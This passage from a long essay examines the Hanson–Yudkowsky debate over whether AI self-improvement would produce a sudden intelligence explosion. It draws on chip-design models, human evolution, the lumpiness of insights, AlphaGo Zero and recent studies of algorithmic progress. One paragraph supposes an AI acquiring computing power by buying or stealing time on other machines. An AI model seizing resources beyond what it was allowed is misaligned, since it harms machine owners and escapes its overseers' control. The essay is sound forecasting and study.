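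Yudkowsky contrasted this with a world in which the researchers are themselves emulations, or uploads, running on the chips they design. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every eighteen months of research as the researchers experience it. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. If y is the time the researchers have experienced and computer speed is e<sup>y</sup>, then dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at a finite time C. With doublings that take eighteen months, nine months and so on, this happens after three years.

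If chip design in the model stalls after eight doublings and needs ten years of research to resume, the delay lasts about two weeks, because the uploads are by then thinking 256 times as fast as humans. If they received chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would speed up 64-fold, whereas Intel's had barely changed. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and missed the interesting part of the problem, because its researchers became faster without becoming smarter.

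Hanson reported on 10 December that Yudkowsky considered it a myth that chip developers needed the latest chips to keep up their pace, but that "chip expert Jed Harris seems to disagree". Harris, who had worked at Intel for some time, including two years in process engineering, estimated in comments on the post that progress rose nearly in proportion to computing power. Engineers relied on simulations, and they could not generally replace one fast processor with many slow ones, because software for many processors was hard to write and change. He thought a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. He was less sure about the manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors can be. Much of that work was physical experiment, so he cautiously assumed that it would not speed up. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't known how heavily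 Intel depended on simulating the physics of its chips.

Harris also noted that even as chips became hundreds of times more complex, design cycles had stayed about the same length, because better computers had made up for the extra difficulty. Each generation of chips helps to make the next, and the result is steady exponential growth.

His point reaches the uploads too. A researcher who runs at the speed of the latest chip never experiences a faster computer. A chip that is twice as fast does twice as much per second, but the researcher now gets two seconds' worth of thinking out of each one. The uploads are therefore in the position of engineers stuck with 1998 computers for good. How much that costs them depends on how much of chip progress comes from thinking and how much from computing:

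| What progress depends on | Growth exponent p for computer speed | Time for all the doublings, if the first takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone, as Yudkowsky assumed | 2 | 3 years |
| Thinking and computing equally | 1.5 | about 5 years |
| Computing alone | 1 | no end: each takes 18 months |

If Harris's objection is right, the explosion is slower, but it is prevented only in the last row, where faster researchers are no use. The physical experiments are a bigger problem. Yudkowsky assumes in his model that robots, instruments and factories speed up along with the researchers. He wrote that if they were the limit, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead. If they did not speed up, a large part of chip development would take as much calendar time as before, however fast the uploads thought.

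Yudkowsky explained recursion as a difference between two versions of it, one in which more computing power changes progress tremendously and one in which the effect is small, rather than as something a system has or lacks. Hanson's more general complaint was that he could not see where "tremendous" began in any realistic model. The growth exponent offers one dividing line, at p = 1, but Yudkowsky's test with old and new computers does not show which side Intel is on, because it measures how much the engineers depend on their computers and does not measure how much harder the next chip will be.

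*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that humans' gains from agriculture, science and computers compounded, but that humans could never use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. An AI could improve in all three ways. It could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other machines, so at least at first it wouldn't have to wait for slow physical steps such as building a chip factory. The argument therefore depends on how much improvement an AI can find in software and in hardware that already exists.

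### AI systems that build their successors

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that recursive self-improvement was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but AI companies are now starting to pursue it. Their systems are not much like the AI in the 2008 post, which fully understood its own source code and design. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program sets through many small adjustments. The model does not edit its weights directly, and neither it nor its developers understand what most of the weights do.

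The meta level is the process that trains a model, and the weights are what that process produces. An AI agent that writes better training code or prepares better data is changing this process, and the next model gets the benefit. This is closer to the invention of sex, which changed how evolution works, than to the evolution of a better cat. In 2013, Yudkowsky already counted an AI that writes its successor, or an entirely new AI, as improving itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats the "self" as purely structural, and includes improvement through new data and through groups of AIs that divide up the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows the loop to include human researchers and automated tests.

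Systems differ in how much of the process is still protected. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes AIs that correct themselves during one task, those that keep what they have learned for later tasks, and those that change the procedures for producing, testing or accepting future updates. Many current systems keep what they learn but do not necessarily change those procedures. An agent that rewrites training code does change them, so it partly meets the 2008 definition. Where people still decide which experiments to run and which results to trust, the AI does not control that part of the meta level, just as Lenat did some of the pruning of heuristics himself.

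EURISKO is a reason to look beyond the question of access. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 defined recursive self-improvement by growth in the capacity to improve rather than by better performance on tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a similar criterion, under which a system has produced a "recursive gain" if its successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue throughout a sequence of systems. By that standard, the share of the work that AI does is poor evidence of recursive self-improvement, because an AI could write nearly all the code for its successor and the successor could still be no better at building the model after it.

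Yudkowsky's Intel test would be easy to apply to an AI laboratory, which could do its research with the previous year's models and see how much longer its next model took. A delay of a few days would suggest that AI still plays as minor a part in the research as he thought computers played at Intel. A long delay would prove that the laboratory depended on AI, but not that its research was accelerating. By Harris's account, Intel's engineers depended heavily on their computers, yet a design cycle still took about as long as it always had.

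## Cascades and the evidence from human evolution

An AI that helps to build its successor speeds up research only if the next improvement is not too much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this condition can be met came from the evolution of the human brain. He thought improvements had not become much harder for natural selection to find as apes evolved into humans.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky attributed humans' large lead over chimpanzees to a cascade, a chain in which one improvement makes a different one possible, and so on. He guessed that apes that could model other apes' minds became better at modelling their own, which supported recursive thought and so made language possible. Language led to politics, which favoured individuals who could outwit their rivals, and mates began to prefer the witty. He added "or something" because fossils rarely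 show the order of events. He argued that no single change separated humans from chimpanzees, and that the chimpanzee line never started on the chain.

Yudkowsky's other example was farming. He doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, at least before writing and telephones. But farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, so they kept records of debts, which led to writing. Their surpluses and cities also supported specialists. He suspected that going from a hundred farmers who occasionally ponder a topic to one lifelong specialist was a bigger advance than going from one pondering hunter-gatherer to a hundred farmers.

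A cycle, such as the chain reaction in Fermi's pile, repeats the same step, so an observer can measure its multiplication factor and predict what comes next. In a cascade, each step is different. Farming led to writing, for example, but that step can't be repeated to get a better kind of writing. Yudkowsky admitted that it was very hard to predict what would cascade, and that he had only one example, from a process quite unlike human thought.

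A cascade can also produce a sudden rise without any extra push. In his account, natural selection continued at the same pace but came to a run of easy and valuable improvements and "fell up the stairs". This cascade explains the rise of humans, but it makes extrapolation riskier, because an unusual run of easy improvements could have ended anywhere, including just above the human level.

### The argument from steady selection

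Yudkowsky's case that the climb did not get much steeper has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection pushed for better brains in the human line with roughly constant strength.
2. Ability rose at a steady or quickening pace.
3. If each gain had needed ten times as much selection as the last, a constant push would have produced gains ten times further apart each time.
4. So improvement up to the human level did not require exponentially more effort per step.

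To say anything about minds above the human level, he also had to claim that the difficulty does not rise sharply just after that level, and that an engineer or an AI can make the improvements that natural selection can.

The evidence for the second step is suggestive but rough. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky put 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He anticipated the objection that these are just named fossils and that the dates do not show how much ability each interval added. He admitted that his reply was hand-waving, but argued that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to show a steady or slightly accelerating rise.

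Yudkowsky also argued that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. If full grammar had been far harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, chimpanzees would have had time to reach protolanguage while humans were evolving grammar. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over the whole "poison niche". But a slower rival catches up only if it is on the same path, and in Yudkowsky's own account chimpanzees never started on the cascade. They would therefore have stayed behind whether returns were rising or falling.

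The first step is weaker still. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection had not sped up during human evolution, although the chain he had just described included growing pressure to outwit rivals. In 2013, he accepted that selection on brains had almost certainly increased, since two humans are much more likely than two scorpions to compete over who has the better brain. He also considered that this selection might have become a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. In that case, ability could have risen steadily even as the returns to each unit of selection fell steeply.

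He tried to close this gap with population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes 875 generations. One with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations, which at twenty years each is 1.75 million years, nearly the whole period since *Homo erectus* appeared. So the later mutations cannot have been much less beneficial than the earlier ones, or evolution would almost have stopped.

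The calculation limits how far a mutation's benefit in offspring could have fallen, but not how far its benefit in ability could have. Yudkowsky noted that if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny advantage in cleverness can bring a large advantage in offspring. He thought only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would yield diminishing returns. But stronger selection on brains can simply mean that a given gain in ability brings more offspring. If it brings ten times as many, a mutation that adds a tenth as much ability will spread just as easily. The gain in ability per mutation could therefore have fallen by about as much as the reward for ability rose, and nobody in the debate had a measurement of that rise.

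### Four times the brain

Hanson complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky had "some story" about chimpanzee and human brain sizes that he did not yet understand. Yudkowsky made the argument more clearly, and claimed less, in his 2013 report. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky thought most of the difference in ability came from better design. If enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. The factor of four therefore does not show how intelligence scales with brain size, but it does count against theories that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since five million years of improvement did not require a brain a hundred times as large.

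Yudkowsky's more interesting inference came from the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would favor saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, people may spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient, because each unit of electricity produces more light. Yudkowsky concluded that better brain design had raised the marginal fitness return on brain size, meaning the number of extra offspring from a slightly larger brain.

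He acknowledged that this shows only the direction of the change. It also combines two returns, from brain size to thinking and from thinking to offspring. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century, had only one child, so exceptional thinking does not always lead to many offspring.

The same reasoning gives Yudkowsky's position less support in the most recent period. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and many people with larger than average heads are born without harm to their mothers, so the birth canal probably isn't an absolute barrier to larger brains. Yudkowsky inferred that there had been no strong selection for larger brains very recently. In a footnote, he called it plausible that returns had levelled off enough for better design to make brains need fewer resources instead of making them bigger. What levelled off may be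 how much more thinking a bigger brain produces, or only how many more children extra thinking brings. If it is the former, the best evidence about returns close to the human level is evidence against his position.

### Flaws and bumpers

Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed intelligence above the human level in the comments on Hanson's post "What Core Argument?", collected in their ebook. Yudkowsky argued that diminishing returns should not set in for some time after human intelligence, because the human level is not special and human thinking has many visible flaws.

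He had explained the first reason in an earlier post. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, people would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence. Humans are the first species intelligent enough to build such a civilisation, so there is no reason to think they are close to the upper limit of intelligence. This argument does not establish how large the returns on further improvements would be.

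Hanson questioned the second reason because he did not see why visible flaws implied a lack of diminishing returns near the human level. Yudkowsky replied that a designer could go past humans just by correcting the flaws, such as the wasted effort that, by his guess, slows scientific thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that this did not follow at all, because a person can see that a car's bumper weighs too much and still not know how to build a car. In the post itself, he had accepted that evolution's stupidity suggests substantial improvements remain to be found, but denied that it shows how easy it would be to find many of them quickly.

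Hanson was right about the inference, because flaws show that better minds are possible but not how quickly they become harder to design. A thousandfold saving is large, but it is only about ten doublings, and an AI can make it only once. Some flaws are easy to avoid. The 2013 report gives the example that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which any pocket calculator can do. But nobody had shown that the flaws that slow science are equally easy to fix.

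Yudkowsky added in 2013 that there was no known reason why building minds should become sharply harder just above the human level. One possible reason is that most of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from gains that can happen only once. Chimpanzees cannot pass on complicated knowledge, and there are far fewer of them. If language, a larger population and abstract thought account for most of the gap, a better brain might not bring another gain that large.

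He took this objection seriously and replied that humans may be barely across the threshold, since they cannot copy skills directly from one head to another, as AIs might. He considered the counterargument that going from no shared knowledge to 1% might matter more than going from 1% to 99%, and answered that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing had. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed one-time thresholds, but extremely sceptical that all the big ones were in the past. He also conceded that growth records alone could hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

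### Lucky planets and clumsy evolution

The evolutionary record could also mislead because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Even if its evolution took extraordinary luck, anyone able to study it would come from a lineage that had that luck. Yudkowsky drew here on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which led to a variant of a result Hanson published in 1998.

He illustrated it with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks in a row. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks took about as long as the ten-hour ones, roughly fifty minutes each. A lock's difficulty affects how many people open it in time, but has little effect on how long it takes those who succeed. In the same way, the very improbable steps in evolution should appear at roughly equal intervals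 across Earth's history, however improbable each was.

This helps Yudkowsky's argument. If five hard steps shared four billion years, the chance that a given one took less than five million years would be about 0.6%, so the last few million years of human evolution are unlikely to contain one. The chance rises to about 6% for fifty million years, roughly the time since the ancestors of humans were mouse-like. Yudkowsky called a hard step in that period improbable but not quite impossible. The selection effect could hide enormous difficulty between spiders and lizards, for example, but it probably doesn't hide much between apes and humans.

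A problem that was hard for evolution may also be easy for an engineer. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, but they have evolved only a few times because a partly evolved wheel is of little use. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. Yudkowsky therefore expected each stage to be no harder for human engineers than for natural selection, though natural selection had a long head start.

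The evolutionary evidence does not determine how quickly engineers would progress at each stage. Yudkowsky imagined a project that needs eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. This could happen if engineers had a huge advantage over evolution in the early stages and only a slight one at the end. He would have been astonished to see it, since humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, and engineers who could build that much should not struggle with the rest. This argument is much weaker if engineers reach *Homo erectus* performance with a design unlike a brain. Yudkowsky mentioned that possibility, noting that chess programs had surpassed humans by methods that did not carry over to other abilities.

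### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but would have brought little benefit to an individual chimpanzee. When conditions changed and these skills became useful, the skills improved very quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expected them to find such improvements gradually, without a comparable jump.

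Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would not have had such a jump.

Christiano was mainly disputing the sudden jump, but his objection also undermines the argument about returns. If selection for technological ability was close to zero for most of the period and then rose, selection pressure was far from constant. The fast gains could also have been easy ones that had accumulated while nothing selected for them, in which case later gains might be much harder.

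Richard Ngo examined the objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The objection requires that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thought 50% likely. It also requires that AI developers keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their systems, which he thought only 30% likely. He stressed that these estimates were very rough.

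On the first point, culture may be nearly useless until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first error comes on average at the tenth learner. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. A small gain in accuracy can therefore produce a large gain in culture, even under steady selection. On the second, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers had dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He added that developers often train an AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that its skills will generalise, which could lead to the kind of oversight that Christiano attributed to evolution.

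In a 2021 reply to Christiano, which Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless for work such as building a nuclear plant because they are not general. Such work involves too many unfamiliar fields for evolution to have prepared any animal for each one separately. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet they were general enough for nuclear physics. He argued that since evolution had time to make only limited changes to an ape's brain, a fairly small change in design must be able to open up many fields at once.

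He granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when designers aim for generality, and cited the game-playing program MuZero and the language model GPT-3 as broad but shallow systems. He saw no reason to conclude that developers would first find a system with most of a human's depth and a tenth of the impact. His answer gives good reason to think that a small change can have very wide effects, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change suddenly, or that more such changes exist above the human level.

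Alexander also worked out what the comparison would imply about timing. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, a small fraction of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. He called this a forced comparison, and Christiano persuaded him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee analogy. Alexander remarked that Yudkowsky wanted to replace analogies with reasoning about how AI would actually work, but kept returning to this one.

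## Insight: a few large discoveries or many small ones

Yudkowsky thought that a fairly small change to an ape's brain had opened up many fields at once, and he expected AI research to depend on discoveries with a similarly wide reach. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example was calculus. Newton used it to work out the effects of gravity, but anyone who learns it can use it on unrelated problems.

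Evolution rarely finds one general solution to many problems. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that first evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them reproduce. He thought the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, came closest to an evolved insight. When the ribosome first appeared, it could make far more kinds of protein than the cell needed, which made many later adaptations easier to evolve.

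Yudkowsky expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain a sudden lead over those without them. He also expected an AI's growth to jump once it could do AI theory.

Hanson called this issue lumpiness. Bergal (2019), who had interviewed him, describes it as how far AI will advance through a few big improvements instead of a steady series of small ones. In November 2008, Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead. The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more quality varies between the firms that make it.

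### Why the size of the pieces matters

Lumpiness need not change the average return on research, but it changes how far results can stray from the average. Suppose two AI teams work separately, and each can expect to double the efficiency of its software ten times in a decade. If this progress comes from about a hundred discoveries worth a tenth of a doubling each, the typical gap between the teams at the end is 1.4 doublings, so the leader is less than three times as efficient. If it comes from about two discoveries worth five doublings each, the typical gap is ten doublings, or a factor of a thousand. (This assumes that discoveries arrive at random and that neither team learns from the other. If ideas leak, both gaps shrink.)

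Lumpiness also matters when an AI improves itself alone. Suppose each improvement triggers 1.2 more on average, which puts the multiplication factor above Fermi's threshold. If that average comes from many small, independent chances, a chain that starts from one improvement still dies out about 69% of the time. If one improvement in ten triggers twelve others and the rest trigger none, the chain dies out about 97% of the time but grows much more abruptly when it survives.

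In his 2011 post *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson called the "chunkiness" of undiscovered insights the key issue between him and Yudkowsky. For a local foom to happen, he argued, a team would have to find a powerful insight into thinking in general and build an AI around it. That AI would then have to find the next such insight faster than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself, and repeat. Eventually it would think so well that it would learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows, despite starting with almost no knowledge. Hanson did not count chip speed or the ease of editing code as such insights, because every AI team would have them.

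### Architecture and content

The insights in Hanson's scenario are about architecture, the general design of a mind. He thought most of a capable mind's power came instead from its content, the many particular things it knows.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this on a mailing list ten years before the main debate. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could put them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, answered that the central insight of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He called it one big insight into a very complex structure, which was itself made of small, medium and large insights. This is a good reason to reject Hanson's one-page test, but in giving it Yudkowsky also concedes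 that a large insight may be of little use to a mind that lacks the knowledge around it.

In a 2010 post, reprinted in his ebook with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the people there were organised, and nobody fully understood why this organisation worked so well. Yet nobody worries that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have got many details right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that designers could improve them only gradually. The comparison is weaker if a mind can learn most of its own details, since the designer then only has to get the learning right.

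Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of everyday knowledge, was the test case. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck and that they improved Cyc's code only when new content required it. They planned to enter facts by hand until the system knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He wrote on 1 December 2008 that if Lenat was right about architecture, a foom based on architecture was less plausible, and that serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge.

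Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but it would know nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that a person also couldn't hold a conversation if every word they heard or spoke were replaced, though he granted that conversation is a limited ability.

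Yudkowsky then pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things that nobody could train a chimpanzee to do. He thought researchers should pursue whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that nobody yet knew which one that was.

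Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was approaching the stage where it could support machine learning and the understanding of ordinary language, and that hopes for the next ten years were very high, but Cyc did not reach the point he was aiming for. In *Logic, Math and AI*, Wolfram describes Lenat's forty years of work as a magnificent experiment that mainly showed the need for something beyond logic. Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc. This is strong evidence against entering content by hand, but much weaker evidence against the view that AI needs a lot of content, because those models needed an enormous amount of it.

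### Evidence from other inventions

Hanson based his broader case on the study of innovation, reporting in 2011 that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. More widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Since intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he expected it to follow the same pattern. Older AI researchers also told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He attributed most successes in AI to cheaper hardware, which let people run old methods with more computing power. He attributed recent successes such as Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to better ways of combining many small contributions.

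Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other computing problems gave similar results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that she found improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over several years. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She considered these estimates optimistic, partly because people are more likely to measure problems on which progress is fast.

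Hanson later proposed a direct test in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* If a few papers contain most of a field's progress, they should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Earlier research had found that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks nearly the same in most fields. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look the same too. He soon acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance, in which case every field would look equally lumpy no matter how much its advances differed in size. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be a better test.

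A reader of that post raised a different problem. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and each one alone left the yield at zero, but together they produced 22 kilotons. So small discoveries can still cause a sudden jump if a system needs all of them before it works. Hanson's evidence is about the value of individual discoveries, so it does not show whether such a jump will happen.

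Hanson's February 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* responded to a report by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. Drexler argued that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services, such as translating, planning or testing software, often from separate firms. Hanson called this a claim about the lumpiness of tasks, whereas his own earlier argument was about the lumpiness of innovations. He compared fears of one all-purpose AI to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists have found that a firm does best to make things in-house when they need close coordination or are hard to write contracts for, and that otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

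Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quoted, expected the opposite for AI, because in vision and language a single system trained on the whole task had beaten systems that people had divided into parts. Hanson replied that even the best such systems had a lot of structure and that larger ones would need more. However, one of the two kinds of lumpiness can occur without the other. A large language model does a wide range of tasks, so it is a large lump in Drexler's sense, even if its developers improve it through thousands of small changes.

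### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind, a Google AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, its strongest program yet for playing the board game Go. Its predecessor had used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, studied no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this result as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of accumulated human skill at Go and ended up with a better player. A single laboratory had done it with a simple design, without buying components from a large market of specialised firms. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without the kind of self-improvement he had meant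 in 2008. He admitted that he had not foreseen this and would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, programmers solved most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity was the hard part. He later compared a single large advance to an unusually large earthquake, which should not much change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are. He added that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

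The earthquake comparison would be convincing if anyone had kept as good a record of advances in AI as of earthquakes. Without one, a surprising case should change people's estimates more than an earthquake would. On the other hand, AlphaGo Zero did rely on content, which it learned from millions of games against itself and stored in its network. This worked because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and with little computing power, which nobody can do for a drug trial or a new business.

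Yudkowsky had expected this objection. He noted that humans took centuries to learn from the same game what the program learned in three days. If Hanson's side now claimed that even a very fast learner could not pick up some facts about the real world quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

### One large step and many small ones

Language models offer a better record than Go, because researchers can measure how much computation different designs need to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which discoveries were responsible.

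They first took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to a new architecture, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

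Gundlach and colleagues then compared architectures at different sizes. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, compares all the pieces of a passage with one another at once. Both improve with more computation, but the transformer improves faster, so its advantage grows. In the experiments it was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of computation that developers used in 2023:

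| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

A further factor of 6.5 is needed to reach Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. The gap might come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

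The change of architecture to the transformer outweighs everything else in these estimates, which seems to favour Yudkowsky strongly, but its benefit grew with scale. By the same estimates, the transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and over 350-fold at that of 2023. Because developers were increasing their computing power steadily, a single large discovery could produce fairly smooth progress for years. A team that had kept the transformer secret but had little computing power would have gained much less from it than a rich company.

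This also makes the rate of progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same additional improvement. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore see rapid algorithmic progress in a period with no new discoveries.

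The large figures depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, discussing an earlier version of the study, points out that the study extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of computation, and that the advantage might not keep growing in the same way. It also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than a discovery that needs scale.

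If the extrapolation is roughly right, it weakens the case for a sudden takeoff through software alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's capability only while there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, an automated laboratory could invent much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before it could build a much better AI.

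### What training on vast data shows

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of data and model design experimentally. They trained small models using many combinations of model recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so newer designs helped even with older data.

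All their models were transformers, so their comparison begins after the largest step in the table. Together, the two studies suggest one big change of architecture followed by a period in which better data mattered more. Beren Millidge had already made the point about data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that new designs and training methods were starting to contribute more again. Patel and Han caution that small models benefit unusually strongly from carefully chosen text, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they allowed much larger training runs without breakdowns.

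Scale seems to have mattered more to the best language models than insights, large or small. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the training computation of the best models in its data grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. It estimates that algorithms shared by all developers improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 to 11, and concludes that shared progress and companies' private know-how made only modest contributions to the best models. Hanson wrote in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", which is close to how developers built these models.

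Hanson had not expected machines to acquire knowledge the way they did. In defending Cyc, he assumed that people would have to organise knowledge before a machine could use much of it. Language models instead extract it from raw text. Their design is simple compared with the knowledge they contain, and the same design works for translation, programming and mathematics. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that knowing how to generate specific knowledge is much better than being told it, and the models are evidence for this view. But the design is nearly useless without the text. Neither man's 2008 position describes a system that learns by a simple, general method and has vast knowledge mostly copied from humans.

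The returns on reinvestment depend largely on how fast an AI could get more content. If content must come from the human world, a better learner soon runs short of things to learn. Patel and Han note that most improvements in public data came from better selection of text from the same web pages, and that the gains from selection are limited. They did not test synthetic data, which AIs write for other AIs to learn from. If synthetic data works well outside fields such as Go and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, then an AI can produce its own content, and Hanson's main obstacle to a foom becomes much smaller.

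### Smooth or sudden

Christiano later took over from Hanson as the main critic of sudden takeoff. Hanson had based his case mainly on accumulated content, whereas Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful.

"Takeoff Speeds" proposes a test of whether takeoff is gradual. If it is, world output will double over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Even a gradual takeoff would therefore be very fast, but people would see several years of this growth before anything faster.

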